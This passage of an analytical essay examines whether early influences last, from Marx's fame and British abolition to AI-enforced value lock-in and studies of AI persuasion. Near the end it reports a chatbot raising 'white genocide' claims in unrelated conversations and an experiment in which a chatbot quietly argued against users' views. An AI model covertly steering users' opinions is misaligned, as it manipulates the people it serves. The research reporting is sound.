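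synthetic Marx = 0.52 × Lassalle + 0.29 × Rodbertus + 0.12 × Wilde + 0.07 × others

Ferdinand Lassalle and Johann Karl Rodbertus were rival German socialists, and Oscar Wilde wrote an essay in favour of socialism in 1891. Most of the remaining weight went to Abraham Lincoln.

Mentions of the real and synthetic Marx stay close until 1917 and then diverge. Mentions of the real Marx peaked in 1921, fell until 1923 and then rose almost every year. By 1932, books mentioned him about three times as often as the synthetic version predicted.

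To see whether chance could explain such a gap, Magness and Makovi repeated the procedure for 193 other authors, again using 1917 as the date of the break. About nine showed a break at least as large as Marx's, relative to how well each author's blend had fitted before 1917. This gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They found no significant break when they moved the date to 1889.

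German books show a similar rise after 1917. Mentions of Marx fell after the Nazis took power in 1933, reaching the synthetic line in 1940, and rose again after the war, when East Germany became a Marxist state. French books show no effect. Magness and Makovi suggest that this is because France already had strong socialist traditions. If so, the input would have mattered less there because many others came before it.

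In *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?*, Francis objects that Marx was already well known in the decade before 1917, that no combination of other authors can stand in for him, and that counting mentions of a name measures fame more than intellectual influence. The last objection is right, because a book that blamed Lenin's crimes on Marx would have added as much to the count as one that used his theory.

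The objection about the blend is harder to assess. Lincoln's name appeared far more often than Marx's, and Francis thinks that such prominent names distort the average. Magness and Makovi reran the test with only those authors whose names had appeared between half and twice as often as Marx's, and still found the break. They also ran it with socialists alone, and none of the 18 showed as sharp a break as Marx. With so few authors, a single exception would have raised the p-value to about 0.06, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *From Synthetic Marx to Synthetic Kafka*, Francis again called the method unsuitable and reported that it gave a similar jump after 1917 for the novelist Thomas Mann. Magness and Makovi (2025), in *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic*, answer that Mann's jump came about seven years later, when he published *The Magic Mountain*. They also report that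 their main p-value fell to 0.016 with a newer version of Google's collection, though a test on German newspapers gave 0.18, which isn't significant by itself.

The two sides disagree about whether Marx was well known partly because they have different readers in mind. Socialists knew him, and so did the economists who wrote refutations. But Magness and Makovi quote an estimate by the historian Eric Hobsbawm that even in Germany, where the Social Democrats had hundreds of thousands of members, the party printed only 2,000 to 3,000 copies of the *Manifesto* a year. Marx's fame in English and German clearly changed after 1917, and the more interesting dispute is about why.

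### The books or the revolution

Durlauf, Gauthier and Parent (2025) argue in *Marx's Fame* that the same data fit equally well with the opposite view that Marx became prominent because of the substance of his ideas. They call Magness and Makovi's claim unproven.

The rise in mentions of Marx after 1917 could fit both views. Soviet publishers and alarmed Western journalists may have kept his name in print regardless of what he had written. Or the revolution may have led many people to open *Capital* for the first time, and those who found it illuminating went on citing it.

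How Marx's reputation fared after political support for him ended might show whether it rested on that support or on his ideas. The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 is a better test than the Nazi years, because the Nazis also punished people who might have cited him out of conviction. If Soviet backing had been all that held up his reputation, it should have sunk since 1991, but in 2020 the *Manifesto* still appeared on about as many reading lists as the *Republic*. This counts in favour of his ideas, but it could also be because professors assign what their own professors assigned.

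The economist Branko Milanovic, in *Die Karl Marx Frage*, accepts that without the Russian Revolution people would remember Marx mainly as one of the thinkers behind German social democracy. He attributes much of Marx's wider fame to Lenin's decision to link workers' revolutions in the West to anti-colonial movements elsewhere. But he denies that this diminishes Marx, because outside events make every social scientist famous, as the financial crisis of 2008 did for the little-known economist Hyman Minsky. A reader replied under the essay that the crisis bore out Minsky's theory, whereas the Bolsheviks took power in a country with hardly any of the industrial workers Marx had written about, and then made his doctrine official. The reader compared this to Constantine and Christianity, which seems a closer parallel than Minsky.

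The effects of Marx's books and of the revolution are also hard to separate because Lenin had read the books. Magness and Makovi measure the revolution's effect on Marx's fame, but not how much Marx influenced Russia, which is the bigger question for anyone interested in early influences. Answering it would require a comparison with a Bolshevik party that had never heard of Marx.

Without Marx, readers could still have learned the theory of exploitation from Rodbertus. His theory of surplus value, the part of a worker's product that the owner keeps, was close enough to Marx's that Friedrich Engels spent much of a preface denying that Marx had plagiarized it. Magness and Makovi wonder whether people would now speak of "Rodbertianism". But Rodbertus wanted the Prussian state to bring in socialism and worked for it in the national assembly, so a party of his followers would have been unlikely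 to seize power by force, as the Bolsheviks did. The revolutionary politics that Marx attached to the theory might have taken another form or found fewer followers without him.

For fifty years Marx's influence survived among a fairly small number of committed readers. Then some of them, helped by luck and their opponents' mistakes, seized a state and used it to spread his work. The Soviet government founded a Marx-Engels Institute in 1919, which published twelve volumes of the collected works. The government later founded a state publishing house that translated him. Magness and Makovi expect that without the state's support Marx would still have been remembered, but as a specialised subject, with Lassalle's followers, George's followers and the British Fabians competing for the same readers.

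### Encyclopaedia articles kept in reserve

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because the researchers decide who gets the influence. In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested the influence of new encyclopaedia articles. As Zastrow (2017) reports, they commissioned doctoral students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover. In January 2015 they published half, chosen at random, and withheld the rest.

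They had to commission the unpublished half too, because they were comparing wording. They treated each text as a list of word counts, with extra weight for rare words, and measured how similar two lists are by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose a Wikipedia article uses "ligand" three times and "catalyst" four times, while a journal paper uses "ligand" four times and "catalyst" three times. If these were the only words in both texts and had equal weight, the similarity would be (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Two texts with no words in common score zero.

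Chemistry papers that appeared after the upload resembled the uploaded Wikipedia articles more than the withheld ones, which suggests that Wikipedia affects how chemists write. Thompson and Hanley estimate that it influenced about one word in every 830 in related journal articles, or about six words in a 5,000-word paper. The scientific papers that the uploaded articles cited also gained citations.

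The trial matters because ordinary data can't show whether Wikipedia influences chemistry papers. For existing Wikipedia chemistry articles, Thompson and Hanley found that journal papers from after an article's creation were 0.069 percentage points more similar to it than papers from before. Normal drift in scientific vocabulary should have made them 0.074 points less similar over the same period of roughly nine months, so the full shift was about 0.14 points. But an important discovery would prompt both a Wikipedia article and many papers in the same vocabulary, even if no chemist read the article. The trial rules out this explanation because it chose at random which articles to publish, so the unpublished ones were about equally likely to cover topics that were attracting more research.

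The trial measured what chemists wrote and whom they cited, but did not test whether they reached different conclusions. A chemist can borrow a phrase or find a useful paper through a footnote without reaching a different conclusion. The study came out less than three years after the upload, so it could not measure longer-term effects. The effect might shrink as volunteers write about the remaining topics, since uploading an article that somebody would have added in 2018 anyway only makes its influence start earlier. Or it might grow, if later papers copy their wording from earlier ones.

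Scientists almost never cite Wikipedia, partly because universities tell them not to. Thompson and Hanley mention a finding that only about 0.01% of papers do. A historian who relied on footnotes would conclude that Wikipedia, the most widely read reference work in the world, had practically no effect on science.

### The campaign against slavery

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. Five years later their supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most British colonies, under which the government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. Historians agree that the campaign helped to bring about these laws when it did, but disagree about whether slavery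 would have ended without it.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the British antislavery movement might easily never have formed. Many people in Britain had thought slavery wrong long before anyone organised against it, so moral disapproval can't explain why a movement began in the 1780s. Brown's explanation is the American War of Independence, which nobody had fought in order to free slaves. Each side mocked the other for talking of liberty while profiting from slaves, and after losing the war many Britons wanted to restore their country's moral standing. Opposing the slave trade became a way to earn moral credit. American independence also separated the planters in Virginia from those in Jamaica, who could otherwise have defended slavery together within one empire.

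In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill relies on Brown's work and traces the influences further back. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, ran a sword through a hollowed-out book at a Quaker meeting and spattered the slaveholders present with red juice. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher who knew Lay, later wrote against the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge student, read Benezet for a prize essay in 1785 and became the London committee's chief investigator. MacAskill finds it quite plausible that slavery would be legal and widespread today if such people had not acted.

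Others think that larger forces would have ended slavery in any case. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the Caribbean plantations were in decline after American independence and that British manufacturers no longer had a reason to protect them. In 1985, the historian Thomas Haskell argued that long-distance trade taught people to trace the remote consequences of their actions, and that people who can do this start to feel responsible for the suffering of strangers. Historians also stress resistance by enslaved people. The revolt that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 forced France to abolish slavery there, and a rebellion by tens of thousands in Jamaica in 1831 convinced many in London that the system could not last.

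The two camps disagree most clearly about whether slavery was failing when Britain turned against it. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) used trade figures to show that it wasn't. The British slave colonies were growing in the years before 1807, and MacAskill notes that they produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Emancipation then raised the price of sugar in Britain by about half. Most economic historians now accept Drescher's main point, which seriously weakens Williams's argument. It weakens Haskell's much less, since people can come to feel responsible for a trade even when it is profitable.

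Haskell's view fits the Dutch less well. They were among the most commercial people in Europe and owned slave colonies, but never had a mass movement against slavery. They gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and freed the slaves in their Caribbean colonies only in 1863. Markets alone evidently weren't enough. A defender of inevitability could answer that the Netherlands also industrialised late, and did abolish slavery in the end. But Britain and France had already done so by 1863, so nobody can tell whether the Dutch would have done it on their own. The same is true of Brazil, which held out until 1888. Once one powerful country has abolished slavery, we can't observe what the others would have done without its influence, just as we can't observe whether someone else would have made a discovery once it has been published.

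Reversals are also evidence against the idea that abolition was inevitable. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. During the Second World War, Germany, one of the most industrialised countries in the world, forced millions of people to work.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that the date of abolition was contingent, but only weakly supports the claim that slavery would otherwise still be legal. The second claim requires that no other successful movement would have formed in two centuries. If the chance of one forming was 5% in each decade, the chance that none would have formed in 200 years is 36%. If it was 10% in each decade, the chance is 12%. Nobody knows the real figure. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, before the London committee existed, which suggests that the chance was not tiny. But Benezet lobbied for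 that law, so the two movements shared a source. Even a delay would have been terrible, since about 800,000 people were enslaved in the British colonies when the act of 1833 took effect.

### Six centuries in German towns

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns, but not all, blamed the Jews and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth use these pogroms as a sign of how antisemitic each town was in the Middle Ages. They found that towns with a pogrom in the plague years were more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s and, later, on synagogues. These towns also gave the Nazis more votes, lost more of their Jewish residents to deportation and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Voigtländer and Voth have also looked for the link in surveys from the 1990s and 2000s that asked Germans, for example, whether they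 would mind a Jew marrying into the family.

Six hundred years is about 24 generations. If attitudes pass only from parents to children and the difference between two towns shrinks by a fifth in each generation, only half a percent of it would remain after that time, too little for any study to detect. If it shrinks by only 2% per generation, 62% would remain. The finding therefore implies that either families passed on these attitudes very accurately or something local kept renewing them. Contact with Jews probably did not renew them, because many of these towns had no Jewish residents for centuries.

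The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, as we would expect from the chain. If newcomers with average attitudes replace a tenth of a town's people in every generation, on top of the 2% loss, only about 5% of the original difference survives.

The economic historian Morgan Kelly doubts much of this research. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in many ways, so data on 300 towns may contain far less information than 300 independent observations. If 200 places have two unrelated random scores, a standard test should find a link between the scores 5% of the time. It finds one about 20% of the time when each score is clustered, even fairly modestly, so that neighbouring places tend to have similar scores. Many real characteristics cluster this way, including religion, soil and distance from the Rhine, and any of them could make a medieval map resemble a modern one.

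In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for such spatial patterns to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. This seriously weakens the literature as a whole, though any particular study could still be right.

If two nearby towns differed in 1349 and their descendants differed in the same direction in the 1920s, a broad regional trend can't be the reason. Voigtländer and Voth matched towns by location in one of their tests, and the link remained. They also report that neither general political extremism nor tolerance of violence explains their results. Persistence was weaker in trading cities, which seems to support a real link, since a false correlation would have no obvious reason to fade where outsiders kept arriving. But the major trading cities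 of the Hanseatic League were clustered in the north, so that pattern may be partly spatial as well.

Even if the link is real, the pogroms may not have caused anything. Voigtländer and Voth treat them as a symptom of attitudes that already existed. Their study is evidence that a local difference can last for centuries, but not that a small influence in 1348, such as one persuasive friar or one brave town council, would have changed how a town voted in 1928.

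### The influences nobody studies

In the first three cases, somebody kept the influence going after it began. Soviet presses reprinted Marx, the Wikipedia articles stayed online, and British campaigners petitioned Parliament for more than forty years. It is unclear what renewed the attitudes in the German towns, but they could hardly have lasted so long without parents or neighbours repeating them. None of the four is an example of a single early influence that continued to matter without anyone sustaining it. That may be because such influences fade, or because they leave too little evidence to trace.

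Researchers also choose cases they have heard of, and they have usually heard of them because the influence lasted. Suppose a thousand political pamphlets come out in a decade, and ten still affect what people think a century later. Historians write about all ten and twenty of the others. A third of the pamphlets in those histories had lasting effects, compared with 1% of all the pamphlets published.

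The records have the same bias. Magness and Makovi cite a ranking of historical figures that groups Marx with Vincent van Gogh, Edgar Allan Poe and Franz Kafka, who all became far better known after their deaths. Nobody can list the people who deserved such a revival and never got one. Google's count of names leaves out any phrase that occurs in fewer than 40 books, so a writer who was completely forgotten doesn't appear in it. Studies of old differences between places probably have a similar bias, because a finding that medieval customs predict nothing about modern voters is much harder to publish.

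Selection can also hide lasting influences. Wikipedia affected the wording of papers that never cited it, and a forgotten schoolbook might have shaped how a generation reasoned. Counting only acknowledged influences would make early inputs look less important than they are. This bias is probably smaller than the other one, but no one has measured either.

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the inputs before knowing what became of them. Thompson and Hanley did this by counting all 43 of their articles, whether or not any chemist noticed them. For longer periods, a historian could trace what became of every book that one journal reviewed in 1850. Magness and Makovi's list of authors partly follows this approach, because 79 of the names came from the Harvard Classics, a set of great books whose editor had made his selection by 1909. After 1917, most authors on the full list continued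 much as their earlier record predicted, and only about one in twenty departed from it as sharply as Marx did. However, all of them were already famous enough to be selected.

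## What would make an early influence permanent

Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she could not control what her successor, her half-sister Elizabeth, believed. Mary died in 1558 after five years on the throne, and Elizabeth soon outlawed the Mass and penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services.

Many early influences have faded for similar reasons. The people who hold a view die, and their successors learn it imperfectly or reject it. Rival groups conquer, outgrow or out-argue those who still hold it. New technology changes who has power and which ideas spread. Rulers have sometimes destroyed a view for good but found it much harder to preserve one. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had vanished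 from Europe.

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that all of these causes of change could weaken within the lifetimes of people now alive. Past upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but ends up in a single pocket. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, to weaken these causes. His earlier book compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, calls three parts of that comparison contentious: that society is malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that early malleability gives way to rigidity.

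### What counts as lock-in

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who wrote the most detailed study of how AGI could cause lock-in. A feature of society is locked in at a certain time if people had notable reason before then to be uncertain about its long-run outcome, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

A group therefore counts as locked in if it could change course but almost certainly won't. An event can also lock something in without fixing any particular law or belief. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its institutions might change a great deal later, but the range of likely futures would already have narrowed. Lock-in is a matter of degree, because the definition includes no threshold for how much the range must narrow.

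One problem with the definition is that people can also become less uncertain just by learning something. If someone proved that every society eventually condemns torture, far fewer outcomes would remain likely, but no accident of history would have decided the matter. MacAskill's own term, persistent path-dependence, avoids this problem by requiring that the effect could easily have failed to occur. He also requires that it last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan and that it predictably make the future better or worse, though an early influence can last without meeting this final condition.

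### Institutions that AI enforces

MacAskill, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a world government, or one dominant country, could use AGI to preserve a constitution. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI control of the police and the army, or build military robots that obey the constitution, and store copies of the AGI in several places. The working systems might drift from their original goals as they learned, so the government would periodically reload the original to check them. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to verify their goals.

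*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that a regime could keep AI supporters loyal much more easily than human ones. In February 1917 the tsar's soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on the crowds and joined them, which AI soldiers built to be loyal would not have done. The tsar lost his throne within days.

Such a system would preserve both a text and one interpretation of it. MacAskill compares it to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. But in 1791, two years after the new government began work, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. A stored AI could give the same answer every time, but on a question that nobody foresaw, that answer might not be what the drafters would have wanted. The system could also fail if the original training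 contained a mistake or if someone with access replaced the stored copies. And if the constitution allows amendments, the AI would enforce the amendment process too, so people who changed their minds could still change their laws.

### Long lives, designed successors and edited beliefs

MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also let rulers live as long as they liked. Either technology would preserve particular people and their hold on power.

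The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life would preserve rulers' values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot, as do people's values within a single lifetime. This is a good objection to relying on long life alone. It is weaker against the arrangement in MacAskill's later essay, where an unchanged original checks its successors. Even there, a living ruler who kept learning might come to disagree with his stored copy and overrule it.

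An early influence could become permanent without anyone living longer if each generation chose the preferences of the next. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. He mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation can make the next one agree with it. This could happen without a dictator, because ordinary parents might prefer children who share the moral views of their time.

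Designing successors to hold a view could make it last far longer. In the example of the two towns, where one child in ten switched sides, the gap between the towns halved in about three generations. If design reduced switching to one child in a million, halving the gap would take about 350,000 generations. However, designers would have to be extremely accurate, and everyone would have to keep using the technology. A group that carefully checked every successor might also lose ground to one that expanded faster and cared less whether its successors agreed with it.

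People may also learn to edit their own beliefs precisely. MacAskill imagines a believer who chooses to become unshakeably certain of a religion, and communities that press their members to permanently abhor views the community considers racist or communist. No later evidence could change such a belief, just as none could persuade a Bayesian who gives a theory zero probability. A second edit could still undo the first, but a person who is certain has no reason to want one. A society would recover more easily than the person, as long as people with fixed beliefs did not hold power forever.

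### Fewer rivals and surprises

The Khmer Rouge tried to remake Cambodia by killing or expelling everyone who might oppose them, and they lost power in 1979 because Vietnam invaded. A world government would have no neighbour to invade it. MacAskill adds that a world dictator would face no pressure to justify moral views to opponents, and might never hear an opposing argument. New inventions can also threaten a regime, but they would become rarer as people discovered most of what there is to discover, and advanced AI could predict many of the remaining threats.

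A dictator could still reflect and change course, or give up power, and factions inside the government could compete in place of foreign rivals. Hanson also doubts that one power would take over at all. He thinks only a very sudden jump in a single AI system's abilities could make that happen, and he considers such a jump unlikely. The argument in MacAskill's later essay requires a less extreme event. He expects AI to speed up AI research so much that a small lead for one country or alliance could soon become decisive. That is plausible, but it depends on how well the leader can stop others from copying or stealing its methods.

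Even without a single dominant power, groups might keep what they hold if defence became much easier than attack. Past defensive advantages never lasted, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks one might last in space, where the distances between stars could let each group defend its own systems indefinitely. The first division of territory would then have a lasting effect on which values guided each part of space, and groups so far apart could hardly keep debating those values with each other.

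### Assistants that remember who people were

People's values could also become harder to change without any ruler intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, two equations describe each person:

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

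change in M = λ × (V − M)

V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would best suit present circumstances. The assistant pulls the person's values towards M with strength α, experience pulls them towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates M at rate λ. The model assumes that some values fit the circumstances best, which is easier to accept for practical norms than for ultimate values.

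Suppose circumstances suddenly change. By these equations, at the model's default settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a person without an assistant closes half the gap to the new best values in about 14 steps. This takes about 25 steps with an assistant of strength 0.1 and about 80 with one of strength 0.5. If the stronger assistant updates five times as fast, it takes about 27 steps. Tomašev and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 people. In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so they keep relying on it even when both are out of date.

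They describe this as a form of value lock-in, and in one simulation a strongly influenced population seemed trapped after a shock. But that simulation ran for only 120 steps after the shock, and by the equations above, more than a third of the gap should still have been left at that point. The old values keep fading as long as the assistant learns at all, so slow learning only delays the change. The person stops permanently short of E only if the assistant's picture of them never changes. In that case they settle α/(α + w) of the way from E back to the old values, which is two-thirds of the way when α is 0.1. The same formula applies to a common source that ignores new evidence.

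### From ten years to forever

A group that wants permanent control might not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Their control could also expand, from staying in office to fixing particular laws.

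Whether leaders can make an early influence permanent by staying in power depends on how fast their risk of losing power falls. Suppose they have a 20% chance of losing power in the first ten years. If the risk stays at 20% in every decade, they have an 11% chance of lasting a century. If each period is instead twice as long as the one before, and the risk in each is still 20%, they have the same 11% chance of lasting about 10,000 years. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, they have a 65% chance of never losing power. The third case resembles the chain in which a view became harder to dislodge with every generation.

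MacAskill cites the long history of rulers purging their opponents as evidence that people would try to make their influence permanent. He also notes that holding on to power helps with almost any goal, and that people may think it reckless to leave the future open to fascists or communists. This shows that the motive is common, but it is little evidence about whether the risk of losing power would fall fast enough, since none of the historical regimes he mentions had the technology he describes.

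He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If the future could only turn out well or badly, and both were equally likely today, a fall of a third would mean that one outcome had a probability of about 79% by 2100.

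The figure is his judgment, and he doesn't derive it from data or a model. He cites forecasts that in 2025 gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100, but someone could accept those forecasts and every mechanism above and still choose a much smaller or larger number. Others who take lock-in seriously are also cautious. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Moorhouse writes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he is not confident that the effects of present actions could persist for millions of years, though he finds it plausible enough to affect priorities.

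### Small influences and deadlines

A small influence, such as one book, could make a lasting difference if it affects public opinion at the moment when a regime or a set of values becomes permanent, even if its effect on opinion would have faded later.

Suppose a country will hold a single vote on whether to ban parents from fixing their children's beliefs, and an AI-enforced constitution will make the result permanent. On average, half the voters would support the ban, but chance events typically move support by about five percentage points in either direction. A popular book adds four points of support when it comes out, and a fifth of its remaining effect disappears each year. The table uses a normal distribution for the chance shifts in support.

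| Years between the book and the vote | Support the book still adds | Chance that the ban passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points | 79% |
| 3 | 2 points | 66% |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 53% |
| 30 | 0.005 points | 50.04% |

With a three-year wait, the book raises the ban's chance of passing from 50% to 66%. Ten years after publication, the book still affects hardly anyone's opinion, but it may have permanently changed the constitution.

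The book matters this much only because the vote is close. If average support were 65%, the ban would almost certainly pass anyway, and a book published three years before the vote would raise its chance of passing by about a tenth of a percentage point. Most early influences will probably have effects closer to that size, because they concern questions that aren't evenly balanced when an irreversible decision is made, or that no such decision ever settles.

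How soon the vote is likely to happen also matters. If it has a 2% chance of taking place each year, about 9% of the book's original effect remains on average when it does. If the chance is 10% a year, 36% remains. So if MacAskill is right that AI brings irreversible decisions closer, early influences will have less time to fade before those decisions and will matter more, even if they fade at the same rate as before.

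An old influence can also become permanent if people maintain it until the deadline. MacAskill suggests the American founders might turn out to be an example. If the United States developed superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, values written down in 1787 could guide the distant future. People would have had to maintain the founders' influence only until machines could take over.

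People can sometimes postpone or hasten an irreversible decision, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists doing so deliberately among the ways to improve how people make such decisions. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one commenter argues for pausing AI development immediately, because otherwise people will permanently lose the chance to make the first human-level AI systems competent moral advisers instead of flatterers. A reply suggests that a pause two years later would be more useful, plausibly ten times more, because AI could then help with the work. This argument is convincing for research problems, but less so for habits of thought that the first AI advisers would already have spread.

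### Deliberation without competition

Postponing a decision is difficult while people are competing, because anyone who stops to think may fall behind. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what kind of world they want, and each has a trustworthy AI system that earns money, provides protection and gathers influence for its owner. Alice and Bob can then take years to think and talk before telling their AI systems how to use that influence. Without this separation, competition might push them towards whichever beliefs help people win, and Christiano doesn't want the answer to a moral question to depend on that.

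He sees several difficulties. Persuasion belongs to both activities, since Alice has to listen to other people to learn, but some of them may be trying to manipulate her. Bargaining is also hard to postpone, because Alice and Bob might promise to treat each other fairly while neither knows who will end up stronger, but by the time they finish talking, one may be far ahead and no longer willing to make that promise. Competition also sometimes forces people to notice that their ideas don't work.

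Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about how people could reason better, thinks the last difficulty may be fatal. In Dai's view, present norms of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered and to keep up economically. If so, people may never have learned to reason well without that pressure. Dai also suggests that beliefs serve partly as signals to other people, so standards of argument could drift as fashions do. Competition used to favour groups whose standards happened to improve, and without it nothing might correct the groups whose standards got worse.

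Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to find, since nobody can observe the far future, but saw severe backsliding already under way in American politics. Dai thinks that failures of deliberation could easily lose us more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones.

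Dai and Christiano disagree partly about what makes early mistakes fade. Dai thinks competition did much to keep societies from going astray, while Christiano expects people to recover from most bad ideas without it. Dai's argument is stronger for factual reasoning than for moral reasoning. An army with a false theory of ballistics tends to lose to one with a true theory, but a cruel cause doesn't reliably make an army lose to one with a kind cause. Competition may therefore have preserved good habits of checking facts while doing little to correct moral errors.

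Hanson raises a different problem for any plan that limits competition so that people can reflect. In his 2022 book, MacAskill recommends a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, and accepts that this may require locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change people's values. He also thinks that central powers strong enough to limit competition between nations would make values converge much faster than competition would.

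Christiano's plan avoids part of this problem because the AI systems would keep competing. But he considers the ability to lock in a mistaken view one of the largest dangers that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. Whoever enforced those restrictions on everyone, for as long as the danger lasted, would need much of the power that worries Hanson.

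## How advice from AI systems could tilt collective reflection

In Christiano's plan, Alice and Bob take years to work out what they want, and they would probably ask AI systems for help. Many people already do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. A few companies make most of the models these chatbots use.

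A chatbot's habit, such as mentioning personal freedom before fairness, recurs in millions of conversations, and the model fits each answer to the person asking. By contrast, people usually read a book once, alongside other books, and its author can't reply to their doubts. Developers may also train later models on conversations with chatbots, or on text that people wrote with a model's help. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that two people who disagree can each change their position somewhat, but a user can hardly change a model's, so the user does most of the adjusting.

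On the other hand, developers often replace an AI model within a year or two, whereas the text of *The Communist Manifesto* has barely changed since 1848. In the earlier model of a common source, with a weight of 1% on the source and 9% on the evidence, a source that is always 10 points off in the same direction moves opinion by 1 point. If a new source arrived in every round, each 10 points off in a random direction, the typical shift would be only about 0.2 points. But the shift would be this small only if new AI models didn't inherit the old ones' tilts, and they may well inherit them if developers keep using similar training data.

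Companies also compete, and they can correct a model that millions of people already use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. Users noticed quickly, and Grok's developer fixed the problem. A mild tilt that every chatbot shared would be much harder to notice, and nobody could escape it by switching to another chatbot.

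### Whether advice changes opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

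A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the persuasive effect remained. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer. AI models in these experiments were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. Among participants who answered a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and chance could easily explain an effect that small.

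These effects don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect remained after one month, and 40% of what was left remained after each further month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. In the follow-up, where the typical gap was ten months, about a seventh remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the shift disappears quickly and the rest fades slowly. The earlier chain in which a view became harder to dislodge over time behaved similarly.

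An effect that fades could still matter if it is repeated. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation about the same issue every month, each one adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the total survives until the next. The shift in their opinion would eventually be 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 points just before the next. This assumes that the effects add up and that people keep having such conversations.

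Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to test persuasion in more ordinary use. Before the experiment began, 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had a normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

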